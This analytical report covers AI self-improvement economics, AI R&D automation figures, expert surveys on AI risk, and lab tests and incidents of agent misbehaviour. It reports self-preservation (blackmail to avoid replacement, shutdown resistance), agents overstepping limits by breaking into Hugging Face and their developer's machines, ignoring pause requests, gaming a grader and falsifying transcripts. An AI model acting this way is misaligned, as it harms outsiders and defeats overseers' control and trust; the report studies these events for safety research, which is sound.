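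After one year the three columns differ by at most 14 per cent, so a researcher with a noisy test of capability could hardly tell which curve a system was on. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and this small difference is one reason to take that warning seriously.

### What sets the exponent

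Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), splits these returns into parts that are measurable in principle. Most of the team are university economists, and Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

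They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. By one simple measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A better algorithm affects the search for the next one directly, either by opening up new ideas or by using up the easy ones. It also has an indirect effect, because better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which can then help with the search. If computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed, p is the sum of the two effects:

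p = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. In an invented example, making algorithms 1 per cent better directly raises the rate of improvement by 0.4 per cent. It also makes AI systems 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by another 0.2 per cent. Then p = 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and progress gradually slows. If AI systems became more useful in research, so that the 0.2 rose to 0.35, p would be 1.1 and progress would speed up without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration".

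In older industries the direct effect has been well below 1. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

Thorstad relied on this pattern in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argued that ideas for improving AI would also become harder to find, and that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in performance. He considered sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim and thought its supporters had offered far too little evidence for it.

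His argument from chips has a gap, because better chips didn't produce more chip engineers. If AI systems did the research, better algorithms would supply more researchers, since twice as many copies of a program can run on the same machines if each needs half the computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore asked how often algorithmic efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, a fully automated workforce would more than double in size with each doubling of effort, and progress would accelerate even without more chips. They concluded from past rates of progress that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

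The past figures on returns to research effort come from years when companies were also buying many more chips for their researchers' experiments. Some of the progress credited to research effort may therefore have come from the added computing power. If so, an automated workforce with no new chips would achieve less than the figures suggest.

### Bottlenecks

A process with several stages can go only as fast as its slowest stage allows. Suppose AI did 80 per cent of a research project instantly and people did the other 20 per cent at their usual speed. The project would finish five times sooner, and no further improvement in the AI could speed it up. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into a textbook case of it, because its Claude models now write code faster than its engineers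 can review it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that in Anthropic's study of its own staff, AI agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The company could remove this bottleneck by letting AI systems check the work too, but then people would know less about what the systems were doing.

Experiments may be harder to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power for the final training of models, and the rest for experiments. A thousand automated researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on whether clever thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive.

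Some improvements in algorithms also help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula: capability equals training compute (the computing power used for training) multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless training compute also increases.

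Uneven progress can have the same effect. If training a model requires two processes that each cost $1 million, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably improve some parts of the work more than others.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps to pick apples. Many researchers believe that agents have so far found only the easy improvements. METR tested something close to this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain, most of it on ideas that failed.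 METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly tuned version, and they added little. This is evidence of diminishing returns on one small problem that people had already worked on heavily. It is weaker evidence about a company's own research code, where perhaps nobody has tried the obvious improvements yet.

Revenue from more capable AI can ease some of these limits by paying for chips and data. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If this economic loop were strong enough, progress could accelerate even if each loop inside the laboratory were too weak to sustain acceleration. The acceleration would probably be slower, because people would have to build factories and power stations.

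The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a process in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that if computers were on course to replace labour throughout the economy, productivity growth would be speeding up and capital owners would be receiving a growing share of income. Capital's share had risen in the United States, but productivity growth had not sped up, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

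His data predate today's AI systems, although more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. But an acceleration could start in a few AI companies and take years to show up in national statistics. AI might also improve much faster at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, than at the messier work that most businesses do. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a general one.

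### A rough estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback from AI improving AI is already strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from dozens of tests. They multiplied three quantities, and a product above 1 would mean the feedback is strong enough.

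- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 in the units they chose.
- The response of research to capability is the proportion by which research effort rises when AI systems gain one point on the index. Nobody has measured this well.

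The product exceeds 1 only if the last quantity is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which makes the product 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required research effort to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

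Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that the staff worked as if they were about 1.55 times faster. That would be less than 3 per cent per point, far below the threshold. However, Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. This would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, so the 9 per cent would be enough.

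The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the estimate "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also think the feedback has been getting stronger. An average over the 16 points would hide this, because the latest points may have helped research much more than the early ones.

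### How much of the research AI does

Public tests of AI systems show little about how much those systems speed up research, so the best evidence comes from inside AI companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed that companies report figures such as the share of their research budget spent on machines instead of people.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure had been below 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the scale, which Epoch AI designed with six levels from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.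 None of the work was fully autonomous. More than 90 per cent was at the "leads" level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledged the risk in having AI evaluate work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model could overrate its own part in a project, though this bias would have to be much stronger in August than in February to explain the whole rise. The index also measures shares of work, not the speed of research. If Claude took over many tasks that people used to finish quickly, its share could rise a lot while research sped up very little.

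Spending figures have a similar limitation. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) described shows the typical researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably found the agents useful, but the chart doesn't show how useful.

### Whether progress has sped up

METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks to measure the speed-up directly. They published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

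The central measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

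The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in the trend. METR itself warned that the tests favour tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast.

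Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic, to avoid helping other AI developers, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well like to hear that its research is speeding up. METR's access still makes its assessment better evidence than anything the company has published alone. In a May review, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but had faulted Anthropic's evidence, saying that the material in the company's own report would not have been enough to persuade it.

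Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. These numbers matter partly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Its estimate is so close to 2, and its range so wide, that either view is defensible.

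Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Cunningham and colleagues' calculation required for 16 points, but a newer model that scored higher would have to produce a larger gain. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

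Even a true doubling would not establish that p is above 1, because in the simple equation a single doubling of k makes progress twice as fast whatever p is. A new tool that every researcher adopts within a year could have this effect, and with p below 1 the pace would then gradually fall off. Self-sustaining acceleration means acceleration while computing power stays fixed, but Anthropic's stock of chips was growing throughout, so nobody has observed what AI-assisted research achieves under that condition. Better evidence would be a pace that keeps rising after the new tools have become routine. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

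### Speed and danger

None of these equations includes the machine's goals. A machine that lets people correct it and one that waits for a chance to disempower them could follow the same curve, so finding that p is above or below 1 would not establish whether the outcome would be harmful or safe.

The faster capability grows, the less time people have to find and correct a mistake. In the worked example, capability takes eight years to go from 4 to 16 when p is 0.5, nearly three years when p is 1, and one year when p is 1.5. If developers needed two years during that stage to discover that a system had the wrong goal and correct it, capability would reach 16 before they finished only if p were 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect misaligned AI to be more dangerous if progress accelerates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might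 make a loss of control more likely.

Faster research could also improve safety if AI systems did enough safety work. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12 per cent. The company called these estimates conservative, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. Whether 12 per cent is enough depends on how hard it is to make such systems safe, which cannot be determined from a growth model.

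## Laboratory tests and real incidents involving AI agents

Researchers can partly observe how AI agents behave when a goal conflicts with what people want. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a programming environment. In a laboratory test, researchers set up the situation and can repeat it with other models. In an incident, an agent takes a real action that nobody asked for, and investigators have to reconstruct what happened from records. The main incidents of 2026 began as tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

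### Blackmail, shutdown and simulated attacks

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails implied that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair (quoted in Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*). Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair.

Anthropic then ran such scenarios with 16 models from several developers. According to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, which reprints Anthropic's highlights, the models had only harmless business goals. Some faced replacement by an updated version, while others found that their goal now conflicted with the plans of the company deploying them. In at least some cases, models from every developer acted against that company when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. Sluijs's personal website about the study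 lists blackmail rates for runs that combined both pressures: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted roughly this behaviour, arguing that a system with a harmless goal would protect itself because it couldn't achieve the goal otherwise. But Anthropic designed the scenario to include a threat to the model, a secret and a way to use it. The 96 per cent rate of blackmail applies when all three are present, which may almost never happen in a real office. The model may also have been continuing a familiar story, since it has learned from a great many in which a cornered character turns to blackmail. Llama 4 Maverick resorted to blackmail much less often than Claude Opus 4, which suggests that having a goal isn't enough to produce it. Either training makes a large difference or the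 weaker model failed to spot the opportunity, and the rates alone don't show which.

Schlatter and colleagues ran a simpler test of whether models accept being switched off. They gave models a series of questions and told them partway through that requesting the next question would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later questions. The team concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and be difficult to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some systems may already resist in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could well be evidence against widespread resistance.

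The same paper distinguishes this finding from the claim on which an argument for catastrophe depends, which is that future systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause one. A model that finishes a quiz after such a warning may only have given more weight to the instruction to answer questions than to the warning. That would be a fault, but a very different one from carrying on after its operators had explained that it was about to kill people.

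In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install, and nobody had requested them. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-6 Astra from hacking, so the figures don't describe the product that customers use.

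If only completed attacks count, the comparison also combines how often each model tries an attack with how often it succeeds. Two models that each tried an attack in 30 per cent of runs would show about these rates if one succeeded a fifth of the time and the other nearly always. The distinction would matter little to victims, but it matters a good deal to the argument about goals, because a rise in skill alone would not mean that newer models are worse aligned.

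### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

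Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal system that many agents shared, and others replied. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents in the first three hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

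Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. In the transcripts, the agents formed a rough organisation in which one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and some recipients passed parts of the work on to others. The agents developed ways to reserve shared equipment and veto one another's plans, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity. They also overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause, and acted on theories that soon proved wrong.

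On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 servers. They also copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

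### Why the agents did it

OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. By then the agents could already work out the flags without breaking into the target software. After reading the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, however, they had inferred that a grader would also check how they obtained each flag. They were looking for something at Hugging Face that would help them fool this grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags days earlier and received full marks.

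Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding a solution or other agents' records of similar tasks. An AI system classified these motives, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its classifications in detail. The two explanations are similar anyway, since both describe cheating on a test without malice. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

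The lack of malice fits the argument that a harmless goal can lead to harmful means. The agents had the modest goal of passing a test, yet 66 of the 100 expressed interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. An agent that already has the right flag but keeps breaking into computers to be more certain of its score also resembles Bostrom's machine that never stops checking its 32 paperclips.

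The record is less consistent with a drive to survive. Agents often risked their runs to gather information for other agents. Some with little time left set up programs to report on the scorer after their runs ended, which could help only the other agents. One agreed to try something that might crash it permanently, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Bostrom had noted that survival matters less to a program whose copies share its goal, so these cases do not contradict him. The research model's training in teamwork is a simpler explanation, but nobody has tested one explanation against the other.

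OpenAI traced the cheating partly to training. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to it and copied it. The automatic grader gave the agent a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely afterwards. This kind of cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. This is direct evidence for one step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that training can instil aims nobody intended. The aim in this case was fairly shallow, a habit of getting a good score by any available route, and OpenAI could find it in the agents' written reasoning once it looked. Yudkowsky and Soares are more worried about aims that would not appear in an agent's written reasoning.

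The agents understood their instructions. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join it. One vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the email manipulative. But these objections rarely changed what the agents did. Right after noting that the attack was out of bounds, one agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused over whether it was allowed to continue, until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An automated search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

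The agents in July could give sensible answers about what they were permitted to do, but most of them did something else. These transcripts weaken Thorstad's suggestion, based on one sensible answer from GPT-4o, that such failures occur only in systems too simple to understand their instructions.

A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to the causes of its behaviour, and Wijk and colleagues could read only a small part of it themselves. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the reading, and found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They could not run the research model, and their terms excluded examining whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues stated that nothing important to their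 conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the cases the investigators noticed were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automatic grader and seldom about deceiving people. But the same techniques could mislead a person who relies on the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

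### How OpenAI regained control

OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Other agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a group of its machines. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate and then stop the test. On 20 July it linked the test to the break-in, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model.

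Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After agents overloaded an internal system on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed its hacking tests within three days.

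Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. OpenAI could stop these agents once it knew what they were doing, so the incident was not a lasting loss of control, but OpenAI discovered the attack only a week after it ended. Stopping the agents also left material from their attacks in place, and on 19 July agents running on a different research model found it and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuild the affected machines. A more capable system might use an undetected week to copy itself to places its developer could not reach, though the July records contain no sign that these agents tried.

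The main objection to treating the incident as a sign of future incidents is that OpenAI had left out many of its usual protections. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its products, it found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The company also calculated that its system for monitoring written reasoning, which it had not used in these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

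These findings come from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. They are still plausible, because a model given a clear instruction to stay within bounds is usually less likely to stray. But with tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a hundredfold reduction could leave some that misbehave, and a single request for help was enough to start the message board. Developers also need to test models without safeguards to learn what the models can do, so they will keep creating conditions like those of July.

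### Incidents at other organisations

In 2026, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters disabled. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

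The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Unclear instructions probably contributed, but they are a poor excuse in the example Willison describes, in which one agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it. A human tester would know this was wrong without a written rule.

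Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported. Together with the British incident, this makes it hard to blame the events at Hugging Face on one unusual research model, because models from two companies, in tests run by three organisations, attacked outsiders whom nobody had asked them to attack. Still, there are only a handful of these cases, and all come from hacking tests, where the agents' whole task was to break into something.

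### A sceptical reading of the record to 2025

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) looked for evidence from 2023 to 2025 of the developments that predictions of catastrophe depend on. He found no sustained recursive self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness, and no lethal misalignment that people could not correct. He concluded that the danger from superintelligence was a speculative hypothesis that distracted people from surveillance and the concentration of power. The manuscript, dated 30 November 2025, was still under review.

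One reason he gave was that experiments in self-improvement had yielded modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. He added that human researchers had conceived every major advance in the design of AI models, and that performance had risen smoothly as developers increased computing power more than a millionfold, without the sudden jump that an intelligence explosion would produce. He also took models' tendency to flatter their users as a sign of too much deference to people, the opposite of a drive for power.

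One of his arguments was weak from the start. He claimed that AI research was yielding diminishing returns because spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the maximum, whether or not progress was slowing.

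Evidence from 2026 has made some of his findings out of date. He saw no acceleration in the data to 2025 but acknowledged that it might come later, and METR has since found signs of it at Anthropic. His claim that AI systems show no autonomous agency is also out of date. In July, hundreds of agents divided up work, chose targets and pursued them for days without human direction. The agents still showed the deference he had noticed, but those that set aside their objections were deferring to one another.

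His main negative findings still hold, since nobody has built a superintelligence or observed self-sustaining acceleration. The agents at Hugging Face did real damage, but they were trying to get a better score on a test, and OpenAI could shut them down. This gives some support to his view that people can correct misaligned systems with ordinary engineering.

The sixty years without an intelligence explosion since Good's paper give less reason for scepticism than El Louadi argues. For nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research, so Good's theory predicted no explosion, and only the last few years are relevant evidence. Similarly, OpenAI's success in stopping its agents doesn't count against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect people to be able to control weaker systems.

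A better test of the two views is whether misbehaviour becomes rarer as models become more capable. El Louadi wrote that measured rates of catastrophic failure had fallen by orders of magnitude year after year. In UK AISI's simulation, however, the rate of unsanctioned attacks rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although greater skill might explain part or all of the rise.

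## Surveys of experts and of the public

There are no past cases from which to estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity, so researchers have asked people who build or study AI how likely they think it is. Polling companies have asked the public simpler questions.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent. One question asked for the probability of future advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the 1,321 people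 who received this version of the question. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones if machines came to outperform people at every task. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

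Grace and colleagues also set out the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. The median respondent gave it an even chance. However, the median estimate was only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of AI matching humans at every task, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years.

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. A quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and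 another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concluded from this spread that the field cannot agree on anything.

The doubling of the median in a year probably doesn't reflect a large change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a few respondents in every hundred raise their estimates. In 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. In December 2024 the share was 51 per cent, and the mean had risen by only about two points. These answers came long before the incidents of 2026, so they can't show how researchers reacted to those incidents.

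People who quote the result often simplify it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares runs, described the median view as roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep building it (*The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026, from the Washington State public-affairs broadcaster TVW). But the question also covered permanent disempowerment, so a respondent could answer 10 per cent mainly because they feared that outcome, while thinking extinction very unlikely.

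Other harms worried more respondents than extinction did. According to Portfolio, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents were also divided on a remedy. While 34 per cent would have been most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, another 34 per cent would have been if it developed more slowly.

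### How wording moves the answer

AI Impacts has shown more clearly than its critics how much a question's wording affects forecasts. In 2023 it asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the latest survey the gap was still 56 years.

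In a survey by Grace and colleagues, the way the question was asked had a large effect on forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task. Some people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance, and their answers put such machines 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability after a fixed number of years, and their answers put the machines 34 years away.

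Answers to the extinction question seem to be less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method by the researcher who leads the surveys, says that each respondent in 2023 received one of three versions, one of which covered only the next hundred years. The median answer to each version was 5 or 10 per cent. But all three asked for the probability of something like extinction, so the comparison doesn't show what people would have said if nobody had raised the subject. Respondents unused to thinking in probabilities may also write 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller, a concern that AI Impacts discusses. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the question's framing.

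The results are very different when researchers are asked an open question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a University College London team. The team asked "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the replies by hand (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry (Portfolio). In the same survey, 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 per cent saw about as much of each, and 9 per cent saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025).

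The two surveys are compatible, because a person can think AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending human control and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. The 3 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers take extinction seriously, and the 10 per cent figure shows little about how much they think about it.

Survey results also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. A loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, was enough to count as a catastrophe. With this threshold, the experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, which sounds far more alarming than anything AI Impacts has reported.

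### Who chooses to answer

If only about one in ten of the people invited to a survey reply, and 51 per cent of those who reply give a chance of at least 10 per cent, the share of everyone invited who would say the same could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 per cent. The result is informative only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection in its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the group paid people to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey. Among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, the median estimate was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents. A rush of activists to fill in the survey therefore can't explain the result.

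However, if people who barely remember considering the subject give the same number as everyone else, the number may reflect little expertise. It could be the figure a cautious person gives for anything that seems unlikely but not absurd.

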